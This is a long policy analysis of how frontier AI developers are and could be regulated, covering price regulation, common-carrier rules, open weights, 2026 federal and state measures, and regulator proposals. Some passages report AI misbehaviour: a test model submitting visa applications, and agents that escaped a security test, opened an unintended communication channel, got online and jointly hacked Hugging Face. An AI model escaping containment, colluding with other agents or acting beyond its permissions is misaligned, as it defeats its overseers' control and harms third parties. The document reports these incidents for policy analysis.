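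The commission could assume a one-year life instead. Permitted revenue then rises to $4 billion + $6 billion + $0.6 billion = $10.6 billion, and the return, which commissions and power companies usually argue about, makes up less than 6 per cent of it. The main question is whether spending $6 billion on that training run was sensible. A commission can compare the cost of a gas plant with that of many similar plants, but even leading AI experts disagree deeply about which approach will work next, as Goldstein and Salib note. The commission would also have to forecast sales to turn permitted revenue into a price. A rate case commonly takes most of a year, and the model might be out of use by the time it ends.

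The formula also rewards spending. If a developer can raise money at 8 per cent and earn 10 per cent on its asset base, every unnecessary $1 billion it adds to the base earns its shareholders an extra $20 million a year. Economists call this incentive to overbuild the Averch–Johnson effect. A power company might respond by building a larger plant than it needs. An AI developer might buy chips that it could have rented, or insist that its failed training runs belong in the asset base. The formula would also give developers a reason to train bigger models, even if the government was worried about dangerous ones.

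Regulators sometimes avoid this problem by capping prices directly. When Britain privatized its telephone company in 1984, it required the average price of the main services to fall by 3 per cent a year relative to inflation and let the company keep whatever it saved beyond that. But Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites research by Epoch AI that found the price of a given level of AI performance falling by a median factor of 50 a year, with a range of 9 to 900 across tasks. A regulator who picked a number from that range would probably set a cap that was either too high to have any effect or low enough to bankrupt a developer.

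Goldstein and Salib draw a further objection from the economics of patents. A temporary monopoly can be worth tolerating because the prospect of high profits persuades companies to invest in new products. They think AI may be close to the ideal, since leaders profit from being first and followers soon compete those profits away. The argument depends on those followers, because without them high prices could continue long after they had rewarded the leaders' investment.

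### Equal treatment without price control

A law can adopt parts of utility regulation without setting prices. Narechania and Sitaraman would sometimes have regulators set prices, but they also propose three other tools. Separation rules would keep a company out of neighbouring businesses, as a 1906 law barred railways from carrying most goods they had a stake in. Equal-access rules would give a company a common carrier's duties and require it to publish its terms. Interoperability rules would make it easier to switch between competing models, for instance by giving them a common technical interface.

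They would apply separation first to cloud computing, because the big cloud companies also build or finance models and could favour their own. In some respects, cloud computing resembles a utility more than AI models do. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together earn 62 per cent of cloud revenue, according to *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* in Issues in Science and Technology, and a start-up can hardly build a rival network of data centres in six months.

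The case for price regulation can change quickly. When GPT-4 had few serious rivals, Vipra and Korinek's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) suggested that governments might eventually license frontier developers "akin to public utilities", with conditions on safety, prices and service quality, and break them up as AT&T was broken up if all else failed. In the revised version a year later, after many competitors had caught up, the utility-style proposal was a ban on unfair discrimination. Vipra and Korinek based it on how much a person or business might lose by being shut out of AI, a reason that applies even when there is more than one supplier.

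The usual example of such a shutout is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding assistant ran on other companies' models. In May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf under a week's notice that it was ending direct access to several Claude models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan note that Anthropic also had its own coding assistant to promote. Some of Windsurf's users left. The sale to OpenAI never closed. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and then Cognition, another AI company, bought the rest of the company.

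Ramzanali and Rajan want a law that stops developers from unreasonably discriminating between similar customers in access, price, speed or quality. Developers could still sell faster service at a higher price and refuse criminals, hostile states and customers who create security risks. Ramzanali and Wheeler make much the same proposal in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026). Such a law would have barred Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf on the grounds that a rival was buying it.

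It is less obvious that Anthropic should have had to keep serving Windsurf, a company its main competitor was about to own. By late 2025 Windsurf offered more than 20 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so it could reach its customers without Anthropic. Anthropic also said it was short of computing capacity, and a shortage means some customers have to wait. A longer notice period would have prevented much of the harm with little burden on Anthropic.

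Enforcement would also be difficult. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that regulators find equal-access rules harder to police than separation, partly because a business may be afraid to report a supplier it depends on. Safety concerns make enforcement harder still, because a developer that turns away a cybersecurity start-up might be preventing an attack or protecting its own security product, and a regulator would need internal records to tell which.

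The blogger vrypan proposes a different common-carrier rule. Developers could charge whatever they liked, but paying customers could use the output for any lawful purpose, including distillation (training a new model on an existing model's answers). Developers try to prevent distillation. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen some answers if a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed it after researchers protested. A ban on secret degradation is easy to defend, since customers should know what they are buying. A right to distil would cost developers more, because it would help rivals copy models the developers had paid to build, and vrypan accepts that prices would probably rise at first.

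### The telephone company's bargain

Commentators who want AI developers to become common carriers often cite the American telephone system, whose monopoly was less natural than people tend to remember. After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the business, and by 1907 they had about half of the country's telephones. Many of their networks did not connect with Bell's, so some shops needed two telephones to reach all their customers.

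Bell's parent company, AT&T, bought up competitors and kept many others off its long-distance lines. Under threat of an antitrust case, it promised in 1913 to connect independent companies to those lines and to limit its purchases of competitors. Its president, Theodore Vail, argued that a single system under public regulation would serve the country better than competition, and governments largely came to agree. In 1921 Congress made it easier for telephone companies to merge. From 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversaw AT&T's interstate service, while state commissions regulated local prices. AT&T had to serve the public at regulated prices in return for a protected monopoly.

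AT&T used its position to control what customers could attach to its lines. Its terms of service banned almost any device it had not supplied, arguing that outside equipment might damage the network. The ban even covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped onto the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. The FCC sided with AT&T, but a federal court overturned its decision in 1956.

The Carterfone was a more serious challenge. Thomas Carter sold a cradle that held an ordinary telephone handset and linked it to a two-way radio, so workers in remote oilfields could speak to people on the telephone network. In 1968 the FCC ruled that AT&T could not ban the device without showing that it did harm, though the company could set technical standards to protect its lines. AT&T then made customers rent a protective connector from it. In the late 1970s the FCC replaced that requirement with public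 standards, and anyone could plug in equipment that met them. Answering machines, fax machines and cheap modems spread over the following years.

The AT&T case shows the risk of letting a dominant company decide which uses of its product are safe. AT&T had a real technical concern but also a commercial reason to exaggerate it, and its regulator accepted its claims for years. Public standards solved the problem better than AT&T's judgement. An AI law could similarly require developers to state their safety grounds for refusing a customer and let an outside body check them.

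Carterfone is a limited precedent for regulating AI developers. The FCC did not make AT&T hand over its network designs, so the case does not support forcing a developer to publish its weights. Carter's device also did not copy the telephone network, whereas distillation can copy much of a model's skill. AT&T's customers depended on a single wire into the house, but a business can often switch models. A faulty telephone could at worst disturb the network, while some uses of a frontier model could hurt people who have nothing to do with it.

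Carterfone also left AT&T's monopoly over the lines intact. New long-distance companies and the antitrust settlement that split up AT&T in 1984 did more to end that monopoly, and mobile phones later gave customers an alternative to local telephone lines. A utility law for AI could similarly stay in force after it was needed, protecting today's leading developers even though new technology had made competition possible.

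### Public ownership

Schneier and Sanders propose nationalizing failed AI developers. Local or regional public bodies would operate the machines that run the models, much like water or electricity utilities, with strict rules on what they charge users and how they raise money for new equipment. Schneier and Sanders cite Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as countries that already have public AI labs.

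Separating these machines from the research makes some sense. The revenue formula suits a data centre better than a training run, because a data centre's output is easy to measure and its buildings and power supply outlast many generations of models. But the government could create such a utility without taking over OpenAI. A city or a university could already run an open-weight model on public machines. Narechania and Sitaraman likewise favour a public cloud that would compete with the private ones.

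Goldstein and Salib doubt that state-run developers would add much, because private investors are already investing enormous sums in AI and competing for the same scarce engineers. Several readers who commented on Schneier and Sanders' essay did not trust the current administration, or any other, to run the country's most important AI models for the public good. Konwinski prefers a research commons, funded by government and philanthropy, with enough computing power for independent scientists to work near the frontier, but accepts that it could not match the largest companies' budgets.

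### How open weights limit prices

A host that downloads an open-weight model has no training cost to recover, which removes most of the fixed cost from the average-cost formula. Its average cost is close to c, plus the cost of its own staff and machines. If ten hosts offer the same model and one charges far more than its running costs, customers can switch to another, so a regulator has little reason to set prices in that market.

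Prices show strong competition, though they have not converged on a single low price as they would in a textbook market. The Grid's *Are you overpaying for brand-name LLMs?*, a vendor's study, tracked the price of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at 34 hosts between October 2025 and March 2026. A million tokens cost between $0.08 and $0.45. Two hosts cut their prices by about 60 per cent, yet the median hardly moved from $0.20. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, and many customers may not think it worth comparing 34 suppliers to save a few cents.

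Competition from hosts also limits what closed developers can charge. Suppose hosts sell an open model for $1 a unit and a closed model's better answers are worth another $3 to a customer. The closed developer can charge that customer up to $4. A customer who finds both models equally useful will pay no more than $1 for either. Competition from hosts therefore holds prices down most for routine work, less for the hardest tasks, and not at all where no open model can do the job.

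Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, and found that open models cost 90 per cent less than closed ones of the same intelligence. Tunguz (2026), an investor, calculated that in July 2026 the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15 per cent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though the cheapest was still about 90 per cent cheaper. The two comparisons use different groups of models, so they don't establish a trend, but they suggest that the best open models are no longer always much cheaper than closed ones.

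Many customers stay with closed models even though open ones would save them money. In OpenRouter data that Tunguz analysed, open models still handled only a fraction of all use. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 10 per cent price cut raised a model's use by only slightly more than 10 per cent in the short run, which is a weak response if models are interchangeable. Customers may value a small difference in quality, or they may have built their software around one supplier. Common interfaces would make it easier to switch suppliers, but price control would not address either reason.

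Narechania and Sitaraman give several reasons not to rely on open models to keep the market competitive. Companies that host open models still need chips and cloud computing from a few large companies, which can favour their own models. A company can also release software openly to strengthen its position, as Google did with its Android operating system. Under licences such as Moonshot's, payments from large hosts can help a developer recover its training costs but may also raise the hosts' prices.

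Open models also need someone to keep paying for training. Korinek and Vipra observe that the ideal price for something that costs nothing to copy is zero, and that Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because it earned its money from advertising. A developer without such a business needs another source of funding. If developers stopped publishing new weights, the existing open models would remain available, but they would do less to hold down the price of closed models with each new generation of those models. A law that made it impossible to release open weights would have the same effect, and would strengthen the case for regulating the remaining closed developers' prices.

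## How much bank-like supervision do frontier developers already face?

Frontier developers face very little bank-like supervision, if that means examiners who can read a company's files and order changes. As of December 2026, they owe safety documents and incident reports to California, and rather more to the European Union. In Washington, six companies have signed unenforceable promises. Yet the US government has taken one company's models out of service and delayed another's, without a law written for that purpose. Federal officials still examine almost none of the companies' daily work.

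In the table, a measure is binding if the government can punish a refusal, voluntary if it has written terms that a company may decline, and informal if officials only made a request or a threat.

| Federal measure, 2026 | Status | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June | Voluntary | No penalty in the order |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Binding while they lasted | Fines or prosecution under export law |
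| Request to limit GPT-5.6, June | Informal | No stated penalty, but Anthropic's case was two weeks old |
| Testing framework, August | Voluntary, unpublished | Loss of official goodwill |
| White House Accord, September | Voluntary | No penalty |
| Demand to report incidents, October | Informal | A warning, with no stated penalty |

### A voluntary review before release

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several departments 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking skills and a voluntary system for reviewing the strongest models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered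 frontier models". A developer can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that receive it next.

Those 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. A developer that wants banks and hospitals to try a model on 1 October would give the government access from 1 September at the earliest. If the model stays competitive for only six months, a month's delay takes up a sixth of that time, unless the company would have spent the month testing anyway.

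The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. According to Just Security, a legal affairs site, the administration could not lawfully have created such a system without relying on an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nonetheless saw "significant institutional architecture" in the voluntary arrangement, because an intelligence agency now runs the benchmarks and the government manages a review period.

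Some of this resembles a mandatory bank examination, but developers can decline to take part. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects companies that do take part to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests. It also warns that 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and that the order provided no new funding. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the Commerce Department's standards institute access to major models before and after release, but those agreements did not cover other developers or provide for public reporting of the tests.

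### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but the whole public lost access. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States as an export. An online service rarely knows its customers' citizenship, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been a safe way to comply.

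The controls were binding, and they showed that the order's assurance about licensing was limited, because officials could use a trade law to withdraw a model without a new licensing law. Thomas recounts that informal negotiations then ended the restriction. The next developer therefore had no published standard to follow.

The next developer was OpenAI, which on 26 June released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reported that OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration. OpenAI objected to making government control over early access permanent, and Sam Altman introduced the limited launch as "bad news". The administration's approval for a broad launch became public on 8 July, though no law had required OpenAI to wait for it.

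The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the two cases as one system, in which punishing Anthropic persuaded OpenAI to cooperate. The think tank opposes the administration on most things, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to the secrecy and the lack of legal limits. Officials could favour one company over another, or favour a political party when choosing early users, and nobody outside would know. The think tank wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

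Two interventions in one month may not amount to a "licensing system." They show that the government can stop a release, but not that every later model needed permission. Neither company had the protections a bank gets when it applies for a charter, including published criteria and a decision it can challenge, though both faced far less routine oversight than a bank does.

The administration finished the testing framework in early August and decided not to publish it. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). It reportedly states that it does not restrict open models after their release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Center for American Progress article, asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing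 models with foreign governments.

A bank can usually look up whether it will face tougher supervision. The Federal Reserve's stricter rules for large banks start at published asset thresholds, so a bank approaching one can prepare or stop growing. Tech Policy Press suggests a similar approach for AI. The dangerous details of the tests would stay classified, but developers could check public criteria, based on computing or capability, to see whether to expect a review.

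### The White House Accord

Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models but creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

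The first layer consists of internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The controls should also keep the model from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the faults it finds. An outside auditor then makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company corrects the problems.

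Banks divide similar work among "three lines". The first is the staff who take risks, such as loan officers and traders, and who must also control those risks. The second is a separate risk and compliance department that sets limits and challenges the first. The third is the internal auditors, who check the other two and report to the board. The separation matters because people are bad at policing work they profit from. At Barings, a British bank, the trader Nick Leeson also ran the office that recorded his trades. He used it to hide losses of more than £800 million, which destroyed the bank in 1995.

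| Layer of the Accord | Nearest part of a bank | Date the companies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | First line | Plan by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Third line (internal audit) | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | External auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Board audit or risk committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

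The Accord has no clear second line. A developer may well have a safety department that challenges its product managers, but none of the four layers gives that department the independence to delay a launch. Internal auditors usually arrive too late to do this job, since a model may have been on sale for months before they find that the company ignored its own limits.

The original document had no dates. The companies accepted the dates in the table at a meeting with the administration on 3 December, according to the Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post carried as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December and keep its promise even if the auditor completed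 no audit in 2027.

A missed deadline carries no penalty, and no agency is responsible for enforcing the promises. The auditors also lack an agreed standard. Financial auditors check a company's books against accounting rules, and since 2002 a separate US board has inspected the auditors of listed companies. Under the Accord, the AI companies meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so for now they help set the standards for their own audits.

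Supporters can fairly reply that the Accord is only two months old. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the Accord says that its measures may eventually belong in laws or regulations, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start". Having teams and board committees in place in January would make a later law easier to apply. But the six signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer, and a company can leave if it decides the layers cost too much.

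### Inspection by invitation

Anthropic already admits outside evaluators, and its experience suggests how the third layer might work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

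Bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential too, so secrecy alone does not make METR's review weaker than a bank examination. But a bank examiner works for a public authority, which sees the full evidence and can act on it. METR saw the evidence but can't order Anthropic to do anything, and the readers and legislators who might press for action saw only part of it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan for evaluators from several organizations to work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify its safety practices and report incidents, much like the resident examiners at some large US banks. But Anthropic would choose the evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot replace its examiners.

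### Pressure to report incidents

In October the administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traced the demand to an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or poor corrective action, but they cited no new rule that would let them punish either.

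*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, a defence official, would build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days end on 12 February 2027. It also ordered a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, so the reporting system may remain voluntary.

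### What the states require

The binding American rules come from the states. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, says the laws of California, New York and Illinois center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In a safety framework, a company publishes how it will identify and limit severe risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring these documents, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three state laws.

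| Law | Who is covered | What they owe | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, report on each new frontier model, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same large developers | Similar documents, incident reports within 72 hours, dealings with a state oversight office | Starts January 2027 |
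| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same large developers | Similar duties plus audits | Enacted in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Models above 10^25 operations or designated by the European Commission, with no revenue minimum | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports, technical documents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks, but it does not set how safe their models must be. Each framework covers matters such as the level of danger at which the company will act and the security of unreleased weights. A developer that breaks a published commitment, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Large developers also send the state's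 emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

This last duty covers a danger that rules about public releases miss. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a security test, found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet and together hacked Hugging Face. Most of the agents were running an unreleased research model, so a review that starts 30 days before release would have come too late.

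SB 53 could also give the White House Accord some legal force. If a large developer puts the four layers into its California framework, ignoring them would violate state law. The company could still change the framework, for example to drop an audit, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

California's incident-reporting rule is narrow. A developer must generally report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, and must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of model weights that leads to injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A test model that fills in visa forms would probably not qualify. The rule's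 narrow scope helps explain why federal officials wanted their own reporting system.

New York put AI oversight inside its financial regulator. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which licenses and examines banks and insurers. The office is to assess large frontier developers and publish annual reports. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Narayan proposes that New York share confidential AI safety reports with other states through a platform already available to financial regulators.

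The office is in a department that regulates banks, but its own duties are less bank-like. The department can refuse to license a bank, while a developer doesn't need a charter from New York to train a model. The location does put the office among people who know how to handle confidential documents and question large companies. If legislators later wanted real examinations, they would not have to create a new agency.

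Illinois added the audits that California dropped while drafting SB 53. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center treats the California, New York and Illinois laws as layers of one system because they share their scope, definitions and main duties. It finds that together they move American rules towards something like the EU's AI Act. A December 2025 executive order threatened states with the loss of federal funding, and the Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* reports that Colorado, Utah and Texas narrowed or reversed legislation. The order did not stop California, New York or Illinois.

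State penalties are small for the companies they apply to. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A developer may worry more about bad publicity, or about a violation being used in a private lawsuit, than about the fine. As Ziosi (2026) emphasizes in *Trust but Verify*, the details of California's law will matter to other governments too, because the state was the first of the three to put such a law into effect.

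### Europe's stronger powers

The EU AI Act's systemic-risk tier comes closest to giving a supervisor the powers of a bank examiner. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect the model and the machines that hold it against theft and tampering.

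The European Commission can demand documents and require access to a model to conduct its own evaluation. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines for developers can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a full year, 3 per cent would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

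Most large developers have also signed a voluntary EU code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta declined, but the underlying legal duties apply to everyone who sells a covered model in Europe, whether or not they signed. The White House Accord has no such legal duties behind it.

Even so, the Commission doesn't supervise developers the way banking supervisors oversee banks. It can investigate and intervene, but it doesn't keep teams inside OpenAI or require approval before each launch. Its enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so their strength depends on how many capable staff the AI Office can hire and whether it is willing to use those powers against American companies. European officials still have legal authority to look inside a developer, whereas US federal officials must rely on voluntary cooperation or threaten some other action.

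### Most new Claude models fall below the line

The American state laws share a weakness that became obvious in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. Many used "considerably less", according to the passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post. The post adds that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts.

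A rough formula shows how a strong model can stay below the threshold:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of training operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and learns from 30 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but less than a fifth of the American one. To reach 10^26, the developer would need about 167 trillion tokens, or much more training of other kinds. Many models contain more parameters than they use for any one token, so using a model's total size for N can overstate the number of operations its training took.

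A single training run above 10^26 operations brings a developer under SB 53, so the law's effect on a company depends on all of its models. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong post, notes that Kaplan's statement does not rule out Mythos and Fable having exceeded that threshold. If they did, Anthropic remains a large frontier developer and California still requires it to have a safety framework. But the requirements to report on each new model and to report incidents apply only to models above the threshold, so most of the year's Claude models could be exempt from both.

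A developer with $10 billion in revenue and a model as capable as one of Anthropic's best would have no obligations under SB 53 if every training run stayed below the compute threshold, at, say, 8 × 10^25 operations. This gives companies a reason to stop just short of the threshold. They can also use a very large model to produce training material for a smaller one, and California's definition does not mention the compute used for the larger model.

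The gap will grow if training keeps becoming more efficient. Goldstein and Salib cited an estimate that the cost of reaching a given standard halves every eight months. If the entire saving came from using fewer operations, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, and would drop below the EU's threshold three months after that. Some of the saving comes from cheaper chips, so the number of operations needed probably falls more slowly, but a threshold fixed in 2025 will still soon stop matching the frontier.

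Europe has more room to adjust. Its threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can designate a model below it because of the model's abilities or number of users. The Commission can also update the threshold without a new Act. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

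Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 operations would be the simplest fix. The $500 million revenue test would still spare start-ups the heaviest duties, although smaller developers above the new threshold would have to publish reports on their models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition would burden relatively harmless models. This problem would grow as more companies became able to use 10^25 operations.

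Measuring capability avoids some of these difficulties. The NSA's classified tests measure the hacking skill that worries officials, regardless of how much computing power the developer used. But a company can't know what a model can do until after training, whereas it can calculate the number of operations beforehand. Because the tests are secret, the company may not learn why its model qualified even after it has been tested.

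OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested setting limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan is interested but sees drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not reflect later training in skills such as coding and science, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

Someone must be able to check any of these measures. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude have usually been too high, so outsiders had been guessing wrongly about whether the law applied to particular models. A bank supervisor would settle such a question by asking for the records. California can sue a developer over a false statement, but it has no resident examiner to notice that a training run stopped just below the law's computing threshold.

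## What would a dedicated regulator for frontier AI do?

A regulator with staff inside AI developers could check how much computing a training run used, which California cannot easily do. Most plans for a dedicated regulator also call for testing the strongest models before public release. They differ most over whether anyone could then block a release. As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these plans, and the closest thing to a federal system was the White House Accord's voluntary promises.

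### Six plans

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA and funded mostly by industry. The body would write a set of tests and treat any model that scored high enough as a frontier model. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually keep some of them secret, because developers can train a model to do well on questions they know. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, with a majority of independent members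 on its board.

Google, Hassabis's employer, had published a milder version three weeks earlier in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which calls the body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. For now, private auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own safety framework, and the developer would attest to this before a major release. The auditors would see a standard, preselected set of documents, and the company could correct problems before the auditors finished their report. Bank examiners have much wider access, so Google's plan is closer to an annual financial audit than to bank supervision. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, describes the audits as voluntary.

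Days after Hassabis's essay came out, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a FINRA-like regulator that would report to the SEC. President Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, according to ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Claims Journal (2026) noted that nobody outside the administration knew which tests it required, who would fund the regulator or what the SEC would do.

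In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An aircraft maker needs the FAA's certificate before a new design can carry passengers, and the agency can ground the design later. Amodei wants outside experts to test powerful AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, or reverse its release. The testers could be officials or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. The choice matters in aviation too, where the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX and grounded the aircraft only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

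Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed and more cautious framework alongside Amodei's essay. It covers developers that train models above 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. The computing threshold is lower than California's, so the framework could cover models that the state's law misses. Each developer would hire at least one independent evaluator, who would see the full risk report and publish a review of it. Because a company might look for a lenient evaluator, officials could rate the evaluators and assign good ones at random. Anthropic offers several options for blocking models instead of a single rule. Officials might fine a developer, bar it from further releases until it fixed a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

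OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes mandatory testing of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would evaluate them once it had enough staff and equipment. It could recommend changes but not block a launch. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

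In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested regulating AI companies instead of individual models. Regulation would begin when a developer's annual spending on AI research passes a certain level, such as $1 billion. The regulator would then look at how the whole company handles risk, including its security and its use of unreleased models. A company could not avoid regulation by keeping each training run just below a computing threshold. The paper leaves most of the duties open, so it is more useful for deciding which companies to regulate than what to require of them.

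| Plan | Who is covered | Who tests | Who pays | Can anyone block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Developers whose models reach set test scores | Standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Mostly industry | Not at first; later a model must pass |
| Google | Developers above 10^26 operations, until a capability test replaces the threshold | Private auditors check procedures now and perhaps models later | Industry | No clear power in the near term |
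| Treasury-backed plan | Frontier developers, details unpublished | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Amodei and Anthropic | Large developers above 10^25 operations | Independent evaluators or a government agency | Developers, with pooled or public money as alternatives | Yes, perhaps only through a court |
| OpenAI | Developers of the most capable models | CAISI tests models; private auditors check companies | Congress funds CAISI; developers pay auditors | No |
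| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Developers above a spending level | Open | Open | Open |

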